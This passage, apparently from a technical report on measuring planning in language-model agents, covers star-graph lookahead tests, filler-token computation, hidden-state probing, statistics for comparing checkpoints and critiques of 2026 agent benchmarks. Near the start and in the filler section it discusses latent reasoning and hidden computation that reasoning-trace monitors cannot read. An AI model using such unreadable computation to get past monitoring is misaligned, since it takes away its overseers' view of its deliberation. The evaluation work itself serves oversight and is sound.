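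depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model keeps for each token, T is the number of tokens, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 82 and the total is 4,920. Doubling the number of tokens adds only 60 to the total.

None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. It would grow much faster if developers adopted latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its hidden state back into itself without turning it into words. Such a model could still deliberate at length when prevented from writing. Redwood Research notes that the traces of OpenAI's Astra are much less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and that a deeper architecture could be part of the reason, though the cause is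 unclear. A test without a trace is therefore easiest to interpret when the evaluator knows the model's architecture.

### How far models look ahead without writing

The most direct measurements come from the star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling*. Xu and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model at each depth, starting at three steps and adding one whenever the model passed. A model passed if it met their one-in-100,000 standard for beating chance with at least one of five numbers of branches.

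| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth passed |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Larger models handled more branches but only slightly longer ones. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes but failed on much smaller graphs with two branches of six, so graph size doesn't explain the limit on length. The smallest transformer still failed at four steps when it had 32 layers instead of eight.

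During training, the models first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance accuracy. They then either jumped to a nearly perfect score or stayed at chance. Models trained only on six- to eight-step graphs never made that jump, but some models trained on shallower graphs could handle those depths. The difficulty therefore seems to be finding the strategy.

A model trained only on deep problems gets no credit for a search that stops one step short. Mixing in shallow problems removes this obstacle, and Saparov and colleagues used this approach to reach at least 15 steps. Each extra step repeats the same kind of lookup, so a model that has learned a short search can extend it.

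Xu and colleagues also taught their smallest transformer to write out the whole path back from the target, then gradually removed the written steps from its training examples. It could then solve six-step graphs without writing, but only those with two branches. The larger models succeeded at twenty steps with a written trace, but the researchers had taught them the search, so this doesn't show that a model would discover it just because it was free to write.

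The ceilings are somewhat uncertain. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two, three or ten. Two branches should be easier than four, so luck may affect whether a training run finds the strategy, and more runs might raise the ceiling. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples for each type of graph.

The strict test for beating chance can also hide a weak ability. Under this test, GPT-5.4 reached five steps without examples in the prompt. But at six steps it still did better than guessing with each of the five numbers of branches, and its scores imply about 207 correct answers out of 500, compared with about 138 from guessing. Combining the five results in one test would have raised its ceiling to six steps. Evaluators should report the score at each depth as well as the ceiling.

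### Running the test

The evaluator starts by switching off the model's reasoning. Xu and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 by setting its reasoning effort to "none". *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) did it for Kimi K2.5, an open reasoning model, by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of the model's reply.

The answer should be a node number, a one-letter label for a flight, or something else too short to contain any working. The prompt in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* is easy to adapt. It shows the model ten solved problems and tells it to give only the number. Where the provider allows it, Greenblatt also begins the model's reply with "Answer:" so that the answer has to come next.

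Some models write out their reasoning anyway. Qwen2.5-7B did so persistently, so Xu and colleagues excluded it from the tests that relied on prompting. An evaluator should report how often this happens, because dropping only the answers that include reasoning could remove the hardest problems. With a closed model, the evaluator can also compare the number of output tokens the provider reports with the length of the visible answer, since a large gap suggests hidden reasoning.

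The evaluator then runs shallow and deep problems, each with and without a trace. The two kinds should have the same answer format and about the same amount of text. Suppose three models get these skill scores, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Shallow, with trace | Shallow, no trace | Deep, with trace | Deep, no trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
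| C | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Model A understands the task and can answer briefly, but it needs to write out its reasoning when the problem is deep, so its deliberation was probably in the text. With different training, it might learn to search internally. Model C can look ahead without writing, at least on this task.

Model B loses about as much on shallow problems as on deep ones, so lookahead is unlikely to be the main difficulty. The format may be unfamiliar instead. Solved examples can help a model learn the format, though they may also help it find the right strategy. Three examples raised GPT-5.4's average skill on five-step graphs from 0.46 to 0.82, so a test without them would have understated what it could do.

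Removing the trace can also make execution harder. To choose between the Lisbon flights, the model has to add up prices, and without a trace even the best models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably sum more than six numbers they had to look up. The evaluator can check for this by showing the model one complete itinerary and asking whether it costs more than €250. If the model can't answer that, its choice of flight is weak evidence about lookahead.

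### Extra computation from meaningless text

A model can do extra computation even when it writes no reasoning. Greenblatt added filler to his prompts, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths from 45% to 51%, and stating the problem five times had the same effect. The results for arithmetic varied more between models:

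| Model | Problem stated once | With filler (counting to 100) | Problem stated ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The small changes for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. But Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, so a model that gains nothing from filler on one task may gain a lot on another.

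Filler can also affect headline results. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports 34% accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro on questions that chain three facts. According to Brauer and colleagues, its accuracy on these questions was 18% without filler. An easier, two-fact question from the same tests asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died.

Brauer and colleagues also examined DeepSeek V3's hidden states while it added the atomic numbers of two elements. They could read the first number near the start of the filler and the second further along. The sum appeared just before the answer in problems the model got right. It was missing in the problems the model got wrong, although the two numbers were still there.

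To test whether the model used this information, they copied its stored activations at the filler positions from one problem into a second. On systems of equations, this changed the model's answer to the second problem in 35% of cases and produced the first problem's answer in 6%. So the model's answers depend partly on what it computes over the filler, but the copied activations alone rarely determined the answer.

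Filler gives a model more positions to compute at but no more layers. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more positions. Filler should therefore help a model more with following many branches of a star graph at once than with following one branch further. An evaluator could test this by adding filler to wide graphs and to deep ones. Whatever the result, it makes sense to run each problem plain, with filler and with repeats, since the plain version alone may understate what the model can do.

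The model can also produce filler itself. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write a string of numbers before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% in the attempts where it complied. An agent that writes a stock phrase before every action might benefit in the same way, so the action should come first in its reply.

### Looking for plans in hidden states

Scores can't show what a model computed on the way to its answer, but researchers can look for this by probing its hidden states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* used probes at each point in a reasoning trace to predict the rest of the trace. Even for a model the researchers had trained on the test tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

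When the task was to say whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, the probe couldn't predict the answer until the model had counted the last digit. On general knowledge questions, probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace, but usually less accurately than the model answered when it skipped the trace. These early predictions look more like a first impression than the result of a plan.

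A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has a plan. On the digit-counting task, a probe could predict the length of the whole trace, but longer lists produce longer traces, and the prompt shows the list's length. When the researchers used a task in which the trace's length didn't depend on the input's length, the predictions became unreliable. Similarly, a probe that predicts which flight an agent will buy might only be detecting the cheapest fare. The evaluator should test the probe on trips where the cheapest flight is the wrong choice.

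A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store its plan in a form the probe can't read or change its plan later. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn argue in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) that models look short-sighted partly because prompts written by people are unfamiliar to them. On this account, a model's early plans shift, then settle as it reads more of its own text.

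They asked two small models to list 60 random heights and used the hidden states to predict the output eight tokens later. The predictions explained more of the variation as the list grew, up to nearly 80% for one model and almost all of it for the other. This fits their theory but supports it only weakly. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the lists may have become repetitive and easier to predict. They also fitted each prediction formula, which had thousands of features, to only 69 lists.

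Changing the hidden states gives stronger evidence than reading them. Nainani and colleagues, whose rhyming test found no planning in Gemma-2-2B, call an internal feature a plan for a later word only if it promotes that word and suppressing the feature has three effects. The later word must disappear from the output, the next word must change, and so must at least one word between the two.

Of 60 simple programming tasks that the model could solve, this test classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and was inconclusive on the other 36. The test is inconclusive when the later word already appears in the prompt, or when suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense.

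In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort pairs by their second entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote that digit. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed.

This is good evidence that a later token shaped an earlier one. But the tokens were close together, and the model didn't need to compare two courses of action. In another task, a version of the model without instruction tuning had features for both a correct formula and an incorrect one, and wrote the incorrect one. Suppressing the features for the incorrect formula made it write the correct one. So the model had two candidates available at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether it compared where each would lead.

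Star graphs would allow a closer test of lookahead. The evaluator could run the model on two graphs that differ only in their target and copy some of the model's activations from one run to the other. If the copied activations represent a node halfway along a branch, and the model then names the first node of that branch, it was probably using the halfway node to find its answer. Outside evaluators can't run this test on closed models because it requires access to the activations.

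### What an agent can carry between steps

An agent with its trace switched off can still build a chain of reasoning over several steps. If it has a tool that lists the neighbours of any node in the star graph, it can follow the whole branch back from the target one lookup at a time. The tool's outputs serve as a trace because the model reads each result back in at its first layer.

An agent can also write its reasoning in notes, search queries, code comments and messages to other agents. Under Redwood Research's measure, these don't increase opaque serial depth if they are ordinary text, and neither does a written summary that replaces earlier history. A memory stored as activations would increase it, because the agent could build on earlier computation that nobody can read.

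To test an agent's internal planning, the evaluator should therefore stop the run just before an important decision. The context should contain every fact the agent needs but no notes that already state the conclusion, and the agent's next output must be the action itself. For the Lisbon trip, the agent would see all the fares and room prices in random order, and its next call would have to buy a flight. If it could first save a note that the late flight needs an €80 taxi, it would be planning in text again.

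## Combining the conditions to compare two versions of an agent

Suppose a developer trains an agent further on long tasks. The new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, finishes more of them than the old one, and the developer wants to know whether it also plans better. To find out, an evaluator has to run several of the tests described earlier on both checkpoints and interpret the results together.

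### Choosing which conditions to run

Besides the checkpoint, an evaluator can vary the lookahead depth, the task length, the scaffold, whether the model may write a trace, and whether it receives a correct plan. With three scaffolds and two settings for everything else, including the checkpoint, there are 96 combinations, or cells. At 200 tasks per cell, the evaluator would need 19,200 runs.

The usual way to save money is to run a carefully chosen fraction of the cells. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components of an agent in eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of each component stays separate from the joint effect of any two. That design would fail here because it can leave the joint effects of different pairs mixed together, and the developer needs to measure a joint effect to learn whether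 the new checkpoint improves more on deep tasks than its better execution would explain.

It is safer to include both deep and shallow tasks in every condition and change the other factors one at a time:

| Condition | Steps per task | Cells per checkpoint | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare scaffold, trace allowed, no plan | 10 and 40 | 4 | The standard case, and the effect of length |
| A second bare scaffold | 40 | 2 | Whether the result depends on the scaffold |
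| Full scaffold | 40 | 2 | The whole system |
| Correct plan supplied | 40 | 2 | Execution |
| No trace | Opening choice only | 2 | Internal planning |

This takes 24 cells and 4,800 runs, a quarter of the full design. The evaluator can't learn some things from these cells, such as whether a supplied plan would help more in the full scaffold than in the bare one.

Every task starts with a choice among five courses of action, and the agent cannot undo a wrong choice. In a shallow task, the agent can see at once which course is right, while in a deep task the difference between the right course and the others appears only several steps later. The two kinds of task should otherwise match in length, wording and tools. As with the Lisbon trips, each type of opening move should be right equally often in the deep tasks, so that an agent that guesses will choose correctly 20% of the time.

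### A model with one term for planning and one for execution

The simplest model of these results is

S = q(d) × p^L

S is the success rate, q(d) is the chance of choosing the right course at lookahead depth d, p is the reliability per step, and L is the number of steps. The second factor, p^L, is the compounding formula from earlier. If the agent always chooses correctly on shallow tasks, its success rate on them is p^L, and dividing the success rate on deep tasks by the rate on shallow tasks gives q(d).

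The numbers below are invented. Tasks have 40 steps, and further training raises p from 0.99 to 0.999.

| | Old checkpoint | New, if only execution improved | New, if planning improved too |
|---|---|---|---|
| q on deep tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Success on shallow tasks | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Success on deep tasks | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Deep divided by shallow | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the middle column, success on deep tasks rises by almost half, although the agent chooses no better than before. On a benchmark with equal numbers of deep and shallow tasks, overall success would rise from 43% to 62%.

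Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them would be misleading. In the middle column, the gap between shallow and deep tasks grows from 0.47 to 0.67, which would suggest that planning had become a bigger weakness. Kuhlmann, Erdfelder and Moshagen (2019) explain in *Testing Interactions in Multinomial Processing Tree Models* why ratios are the better measure for models of this kind. Probabilities can't go below zero, so when one factor has a large effect, another may be unable to lower them by the same amount in every condition, but it can always lower them by the same proportion.

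Log-odds, which many statistical packages use by default for pass-or-fail data, have the same problem as subtraction here. The choice of scale can even reverse a result. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a language model worked through either a chain of sums, each using the previous answer, or a list of separate sums. Doubling the task's length reduced accuracy by 5.9 percentage points more on the chain than on the separate sums, but when measured in log-odds, the drop was larger on the separate sums.

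Multiplying the two terms has some precedent. Schweickert, Fortin and colleagues (2014, *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing*) studied people who had to retrieve a list from memory and then search it. If these are successive processes, making each one harder should multiply the chance of a correct answer by its own factor, and the researchers found this pattern. But Sternberg (2013, *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*) cautions that such a pattern is evidence for separate processes, not proof, since other models may predict the same numbers.

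The reduced design allows two checks on the model. First, the ratio of deep to shallow success rates should be the same for 10-step tasks as for 40-step tasks. In the example, the old checkpoint would pass 90% of shallow 10-step tasks and 27% of deep ones, which again gives 0.3. Second, the plan-given ratio, which is the deep success rate without a plan divided by the rate with a correct plan, should also be about 0.3 for the old checkpoint. If the new checkpoint passes 96% of shallow tasks but only 70% of deep tasks when given a correct plan, the deep tasks must also be harder to execute. The deep success rate with a correct plan is then a better denominator than the shallow success rate.

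### How many tasks the comparison needs

A ratio of two success rates is less precise than either rate alone. With n separate tasks in each cell, its standard error is approximately

ratio × √[(1 − S_deep) / (n × S_deep) + (1 − S_shallow) / (n × S_shallow)]

With 200 tasks per cell, the old checkpoint's ratio of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.045. If q rises to 0.4, the new ratio has a standard error of 0.036. The difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.058, so it is only 1.7 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 would be about five standard errors from zero and would be hard to miss. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, the evaluator would need about 520 tasks per cell.

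The evaluator can gain precision without running more tasks. Most of the uncertainty comes from the deep tasks, because the agent passes so few of them. Using 300 deep and 100 shallow tasks instead of 200 of each brings the smaller rise to almost two standard errors. The evaluator can also record the opening choice, such as which flight the agent bought. This measures q directly, without the noise from later slips. With 200 deep tasks per checkpoint, the rise from 0.3 to 0.4 then becomes 2.1 standard errors.

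These calculations assume that the tasks are unrelated. If the evaluator makes 200 tasks by changing the names and prices in 20 templates, an agent that fails one task from a template will probably fail the others from it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The evaluator can address this by treating each template as one unit in the analysis and writing more templates.

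### Pairing tasks and repeating runs

Both checkpoints should attempt the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others for almost any agent, and comparing results task by task removes much of that variation. In an example from Miller, two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and pairing the scores by question reduces the variance of the difference by a third without extra runs.

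*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example close to the developer's problem. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one scored higher throughout on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The difference was indistinguishable from chance when the results weren't paired by task. It was 1.7 standard errors with pairing, and 3.5 when each task's results were also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. This averaging makes sense only if the agent changes little between those checkpoints.

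Running the same task several times also reduces noise. In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is answered ten times instead of once. But if a program can generate new tasks, ten new tasks are more useful than ten runs of one task, because repeating a task doesn't make the sample of tasks more representative.

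The best data on repeated agent runs have the same limitation. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. A single agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten attempts at the benchmark, with nothing changed between them. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model always pick its most likely next word, didn't remove this variation. They calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine complete runs of the benchmark per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Those figures apply to the same 500 tasks, so an evaluator who wants to claim an improvement on tasks of that kind in general also has to allow for the choice of tasks.

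Repeated runs are most useful for interpreting a q of 0.3. The agent might always find the right course on 30% of deep tasks and never on the others, or it might have a 30% chance on every deep task. If the new checkpoint executes 40 steps correctly 96% of the time, two runs of the same deep task will both succeed about 28% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. A vote among several attempts might help in the second case but not in the first.

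### Fixing predictions in advance

With 24 cells, an evaluator who looks for improvements after seeing the results will probably find one. It is better to write down beforehand which ratio will decide the question, how large a rise would count as an improvement, and how to treat runs that crash. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, can estimate the number of tasks needed and correct for testing many differences at once.

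*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method with several safeguards that would suit this comparison. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. Here, the evaluator would run the old checkpoint twice as if it were two agents and check that q doesn't appear to change. Another is a positive control, a case with a known effect. For example, the evaluator could reveal the right opening move to the old checkpoint on a random half of the deep tasks. If the checkpoint follows this advice, q should rise from 0.3 to about 0.65.

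The method also requires evaluators to set equivalence bounds in advance, which define how small a change must be to count as no change. Without these bounds, evaluators can mistake failing to detect a change in planning for evidence that planning stayed the same. With 200 tasks per cell, the 95% interval for the change in q is about ±0.11 when q stays at 0.3, so even a measured change of zero wouldn't rule out a rise of 0.1.

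Fixing predictions in advance doesn't protect against a bad scorer. In their audit of ComtradeBench, Zhang and colleagues confirmed a preregistered prediction with the scorer they had named beforehand, but the effect disappeared when they compared the same runs with the true records.

### Why one scaffold is not enough

A rise in q in one scaffold might depend on something peculiar to that scaffold, such as its format for listing prices. The best evidence on how often scaffolds matter in this way comes from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 29,923 runs of 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Its measure of agreement is close to 1 if different scaffolds rank the same models in the same order on the same tasks, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852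 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

The individual estimates are rough because most of these benchmarks had results from only two scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from 0.004 to 0.577. But the benchmarks clearly ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold more reliably (0.935 to 0.994) than the models themselves (0.148 to 0.841).

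More tasks can't close this gap. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10, because every new task would run in the same few scaffolds. If unlimited tasks in one scaffold gave a reliability of 0.5, their formula implies that three scaffolds would raise it to 0.75. An evaluator who can do more runs and wants to make a claim about the model may therefore do better to add another bare scaffold than to double the number of tasks.

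Scaffolds seem to matter less in coding. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) looked at the part of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard where several models share several scaffolds. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular combination of the two for 5%. The figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, were 88%, 8% and 4%.

These percentages are less reassuring for comparing checkpoints. Models on a leaderboard differ so much in ability that their differences make up most of the total, while two checkpoints of one model may differ by only a few points. In Bulut's data, the typical effect of a particular combination is about 7 to 15 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time. Some of that is noise between runs, and two checkpoints probably respond to a scaffold more similarly than two unrelated models do,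 but the effect is still large enough to create or hide the gain a developer is looking for.

The evaluator should report q for each scaffold as well as the average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models in four scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. The average effect of the scaffold was small, but differences in its effect between benchmarks explained 3.2 times as much of the variation as the average effect did.

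### What each pattern of results permits

The next table gives the strongest conclusion that each result supports at each of the three levels of claim. These conclusions depend on the bare scaffolds making no planning decisions, which the evaluator can check by removing components as described earlier. "Ratio" means deep success divided by shallow success.

| Result for the new checkpoint | The whole system | The model when it can write | The model's weights |
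|---|---|---|---|
| Success rises on deep and shallow tasks, but no ratio rises | Executes better | Executes better | No evidence of better planning |
| The ratio rises only in the full scaffold | Plans better | No evidence of better planning | No evidence of better planning |
| The ratio rises in only one bare scaffold | No evidence of better planning | Plans better in that scaffold | No evidence of better planning |
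| The ratio rises in all three scaffolds, but choices without a trace don't improve | Plans better | Plans better | No evidence of better planning |
| The ratio rises in all three scaffolds, and deep choices without a trace improve too | Plans better | Plans better | Looks ahead better on these tasks |
| The ratio rises, but supplying a correct plan raises deep success by the same proportion | Executes deep tasks better | Executes deep tasks better | No evidence of better planning |

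Even though both checkpoints use the same scaffold, a rise could appear in the full scaffold alone if the scaffold ranks the itineraries and the new checkpoint has learned to follow the ranking. The system then makes better choices, although the model itself is no better at comparing itineraries.

To attribute the improvement to the model's written reasoning, the evaluator also has to edit the traces and see whether the choices change. If deep choices improve both with and without a trace, the model may have learned to look ahead in its activations and may now write down conclusions it has already reached.

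### Where the model breaks

Real errors aren't independent, and p isn't constant. Zhao gave the model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 calculations, then chains of 48 that began with the same 24. In the first experiment, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right in the short version and 72% in the long one. Three more experiments, one with a different model, also found lower accuracy on the shared steps in the longer version. End-of-task scores usually can't reveal this drop, because the totals could be the same if later steps were just harder. To detect it, the evaluator has to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed step partway through.

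The ratio can still be valid despite this problem, because it doesn't require p^L to be accurate. It only requires that an agent on the right course be equally likely to finish a deep task and a shallow one. That condition could fail if deep tasks need longer descriptions than shallow ones. When Zhao separated the causes, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for more of the drop than the request for more answers. The agent may therefore execute deep tasks worse, which will look like bad planning in the ratio. Adding irrelevant but similar text to the shallow tasks should help.

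Recovery from mistakes makes the two terms harder to separate. If the agent undoes a wrong opening choice a fifth of the time and q is 0.3, the ratio becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, although the agent's first choices are no better. Recovery may involve planning, since Wang and colleagues found that agents with lookahead recovered from early errors far more often than greedy ones. Recording the opening choice separately shows whether the agent foresaw the problem or noticed it later.

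Agents may not often recover from errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents usually ignored it, and none of their responses removed the error. But the researchers examined only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run that an agent rescued.

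Very high and very low scores also make the ratio uninformative. If both checkpoints choose correctly on 98% of deep tasks, the evaluator needs deeper ones. If the tasks are too long, hardly any run succeeds, whatever the agent chooses. At 400 steps and 99% reliability per step, the old checkpoint would pass about four of 200 shallow tasks and one of 200 deep ones. A short pilot with the old checkpoint can reveal this problem before the evaluator runs the full comparison. A reasonable task length is one at which the old checkpoint passes at least half of the shallow tasks.

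## Applying the tests to recent agent benchmarks

Four benchmarks from the first half of 2026 are presented as measuring or diagnosing planning. None includes all the conditions described so far, but each controls something that an ordinary success rate doesn't. For each benchmark, an evaluator can ask whether a greedy agent would do well, who supplies the plan, whether anyone tested the reasoning trace, and whether length and lookahead vary separately.

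### Whether simple rules can run a startup

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a simulated startup for a year. The agent starts with $200,000 and eight employees, chooses contracts from a marketplace, assigns staff and advances the clock. Its score is the money left at the end. About a third of the clients at least triple the work once the agent accepts a contract, so it will almost certainly miss the deadline and pay a penalty. Other clients come to trust an agent that finishes their contracts, which can halve the work on later ones. But serving one client slightly reduces the trust of all the others.

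Twelve models each played three times. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, the open model GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models finished with less than they started with.

He et al. usefully include a greedy baseline, which repeatedly accepts the best-paid contract and assigns everyone to it. The baseline is weak, though, because it keeps working for trap clients, who offer high pay. Gemini 3 Flash gives a better idea of what a simple rule can earn. It repeated the same four commands every turn, rarely inspected a contract, and accepted 12 from trap clients, all of which failed. It still came fifth with an average of $394,000, which shows that an agent can nearly double its money without planning.

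The top three models mostly avoided trap clients and concentrated on one or two good ones. A script could do the same by dropping any client after a failed contract and otherwise taking the best-paid work from the client that trusts it most. That script is the most useful condition to add. If it earned over $1 million, the best scores would show that a model can find a good rule and keep following it, but not that it kept planning ahead all year.

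The prompt supplies part of the plan by giving the sequence of commands to repeat each turn and a warning that some clients are unreliable. The model still chooses the clients and the staff, which are the decisions most likely to require lookahead.

Models can see only their last 20 turns, but they can keep permanent notes. The researchers call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. This is a correlation across 12 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an exception. It wrote notes more often than GLM-5 but lost about half its money. In one run, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, then accepted four contracts on the next turn without inspecting them.

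That looks like a failure to carry out a good plan, but the prompt may be partly responsible because it tells agents to run several contracts at once when possible. Sonnet averaged seven at a time, and 41% of its failed contracts would have succeeded with all eight employees. To find out whether notes affect an agent's decisions, an evaluator would have to edit the notes and see what the agent does.

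The researchers varied how many recent turns the model could see. Going from 20 turns to 30 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds by 123%. With the same change, GPT-5.4 completed more than 60% fewer contracts, because it never learned to combine its commands. A memory setting can therefore change scores a great deal without changing how much lookahead the task needs.

Every run lasts a year, so the benchmark doesn't separate the length of a run from the lookahead it requires. An evaluator could separate them by setting trust to build more slowly, which would delay the reward for loyalty without lengthening the run.

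A similar simulation that lasts 500 days gives more direct evidence of lookahead. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) reports that the strongest agents wrote code to forecast their cash under different scenarios. This supports a claim about the whole system, since the program does the calculation.

### Whether blocked tools test replanning or persistence

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent some facts about a retail case, such as an order number, and asks for another fact. The agent has to chain tools that each turn some kinds of information into others. It finds them in a set of 1,665 by searching for what they accept or return. The shortest solutions to the 327 tasks take five to nine calls, and the agent has 100 turns.

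Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 52%. GPT-5.4 Mini solved 3%, but more than half of its tool calls were invalid, so its score is weak evidence of how well it plans.

The model has to find its own route, which is a strength of the design. But the researchers report no greedy baseline, and one might do well, because the agent never loses information it has obtained. There are only 56 kinds of information, so a script that called only tools offering something new would obtain everything it could reach after at most 55 successful calls, leaving 45 turns for searching. It might miss some tools, since each search returns no more than 30. Still, the standard tasks contain no traps like the late flight to Lisbon, so lookahead saves turns but a wrong choice only wastes time.

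In the blocked version, the researchers disable some of the useful tools but leave at least one route open. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30% when only one route was left, and to 11% when that route was the longest one.

GPT-5.4 often seemed to lack persistence. It gave up in 81% of the failed blocked runs that didn't involve formatting errors, although it had been told that every task had a solution. Liu and colleagues tested whether persistence would help by telling agents to continue whenever they tried to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per run. Most models improved by less than five points, even though they also learned from the message that their answer was wrong, so more persistence alone doesn't solve the problem.

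Blocking, too, tests more than replanning, because the agent must first notice that a tool has failed. Some replacement tools return an error message, while others return a wrong value without warning. The wrong values did the most damage. Agents passed them on to another tool in 42% of cases, but never passed on an error message. An evaluator who wants to measure replanning should therefore look mainly at the runs with explicit errors.

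The researchers also checked each call against all the valid routes. For 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed standard runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. This suggests that agents choose badly among options they know about, which may be a failure of planning. They may also have forgotten the better tool, since in 45% of these cases it had last come up more than two searches earlier.

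In only 3% of the failures, the agent made a wrong turn and then resumed progress. The researchers take this as evidence that recovery is rare, but the figure covers only failures, so it leaves out every agent that recovered and completed the task.

The longest route requires more calls as well as more lookahead, so the drop from 30% to 11% could come from either or both. The best addition would be a test that gives the agent the remaining route as a plan, since the researchers' software already computes it.

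### Whether a good written plan predicts success

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's plans without executing them, so a crashed website can't lower the score. Another language model judges each plan with the help of a reference solution. The benchmark has 4,209 cases. In 1,109 of them the model writes a complete plan, and in 900 it sees a partly finished task and predicts the next one to three actions. The rest involve irrelevant tools, broken tools or impossible tasks.

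GPT-5 produced a correct full plan 74.5% of the time and a correct next action 77.4% of the time. GPT-4o scored 19.5% on full plans and 57.6% on next actions. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between full plans and next actions to difficulty with long-range planning, but a full plan also has more steps that can go wrong.

GPT-5's results don't fit simple compounding either. If it got 77% of three-step predictions right and its errors were independent, it should get only about 36% of twelve-step plans right. It did better than that, possibly because the researchers rewrote the full-plan tasks to include information that otherwise emerges along the way. The two tasks therefore differ in more than how far ahead the model has to plan.

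In one experiment, the researchers gave tools different costs and asked models for the cheapest plan that works. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest average cost, at 12.5, and a correct plan 91% of the time. But a greedy agent, which always picks the cheapest suitable tool, would also do well unless some cheap tools make later steps expensive, as the late flight does. The researchers don't report a greedy baseline.

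To check whether better plans lead to better results, they had three models carry out plans in two environments, with 200 tasks in each. Each model wrote a plan, received a critique from Gemini 3 Pro, and revised the plan. The results on τ²-bench, the customer-service test, were:

| Model | Plans judged correct, before and after revision | Average reward, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
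| GPT-4o | 35.0%, 65.5% | 0.56, 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5%, 62.5% | 0.58, 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0%, 83.5% | 0.62, 0.69 |

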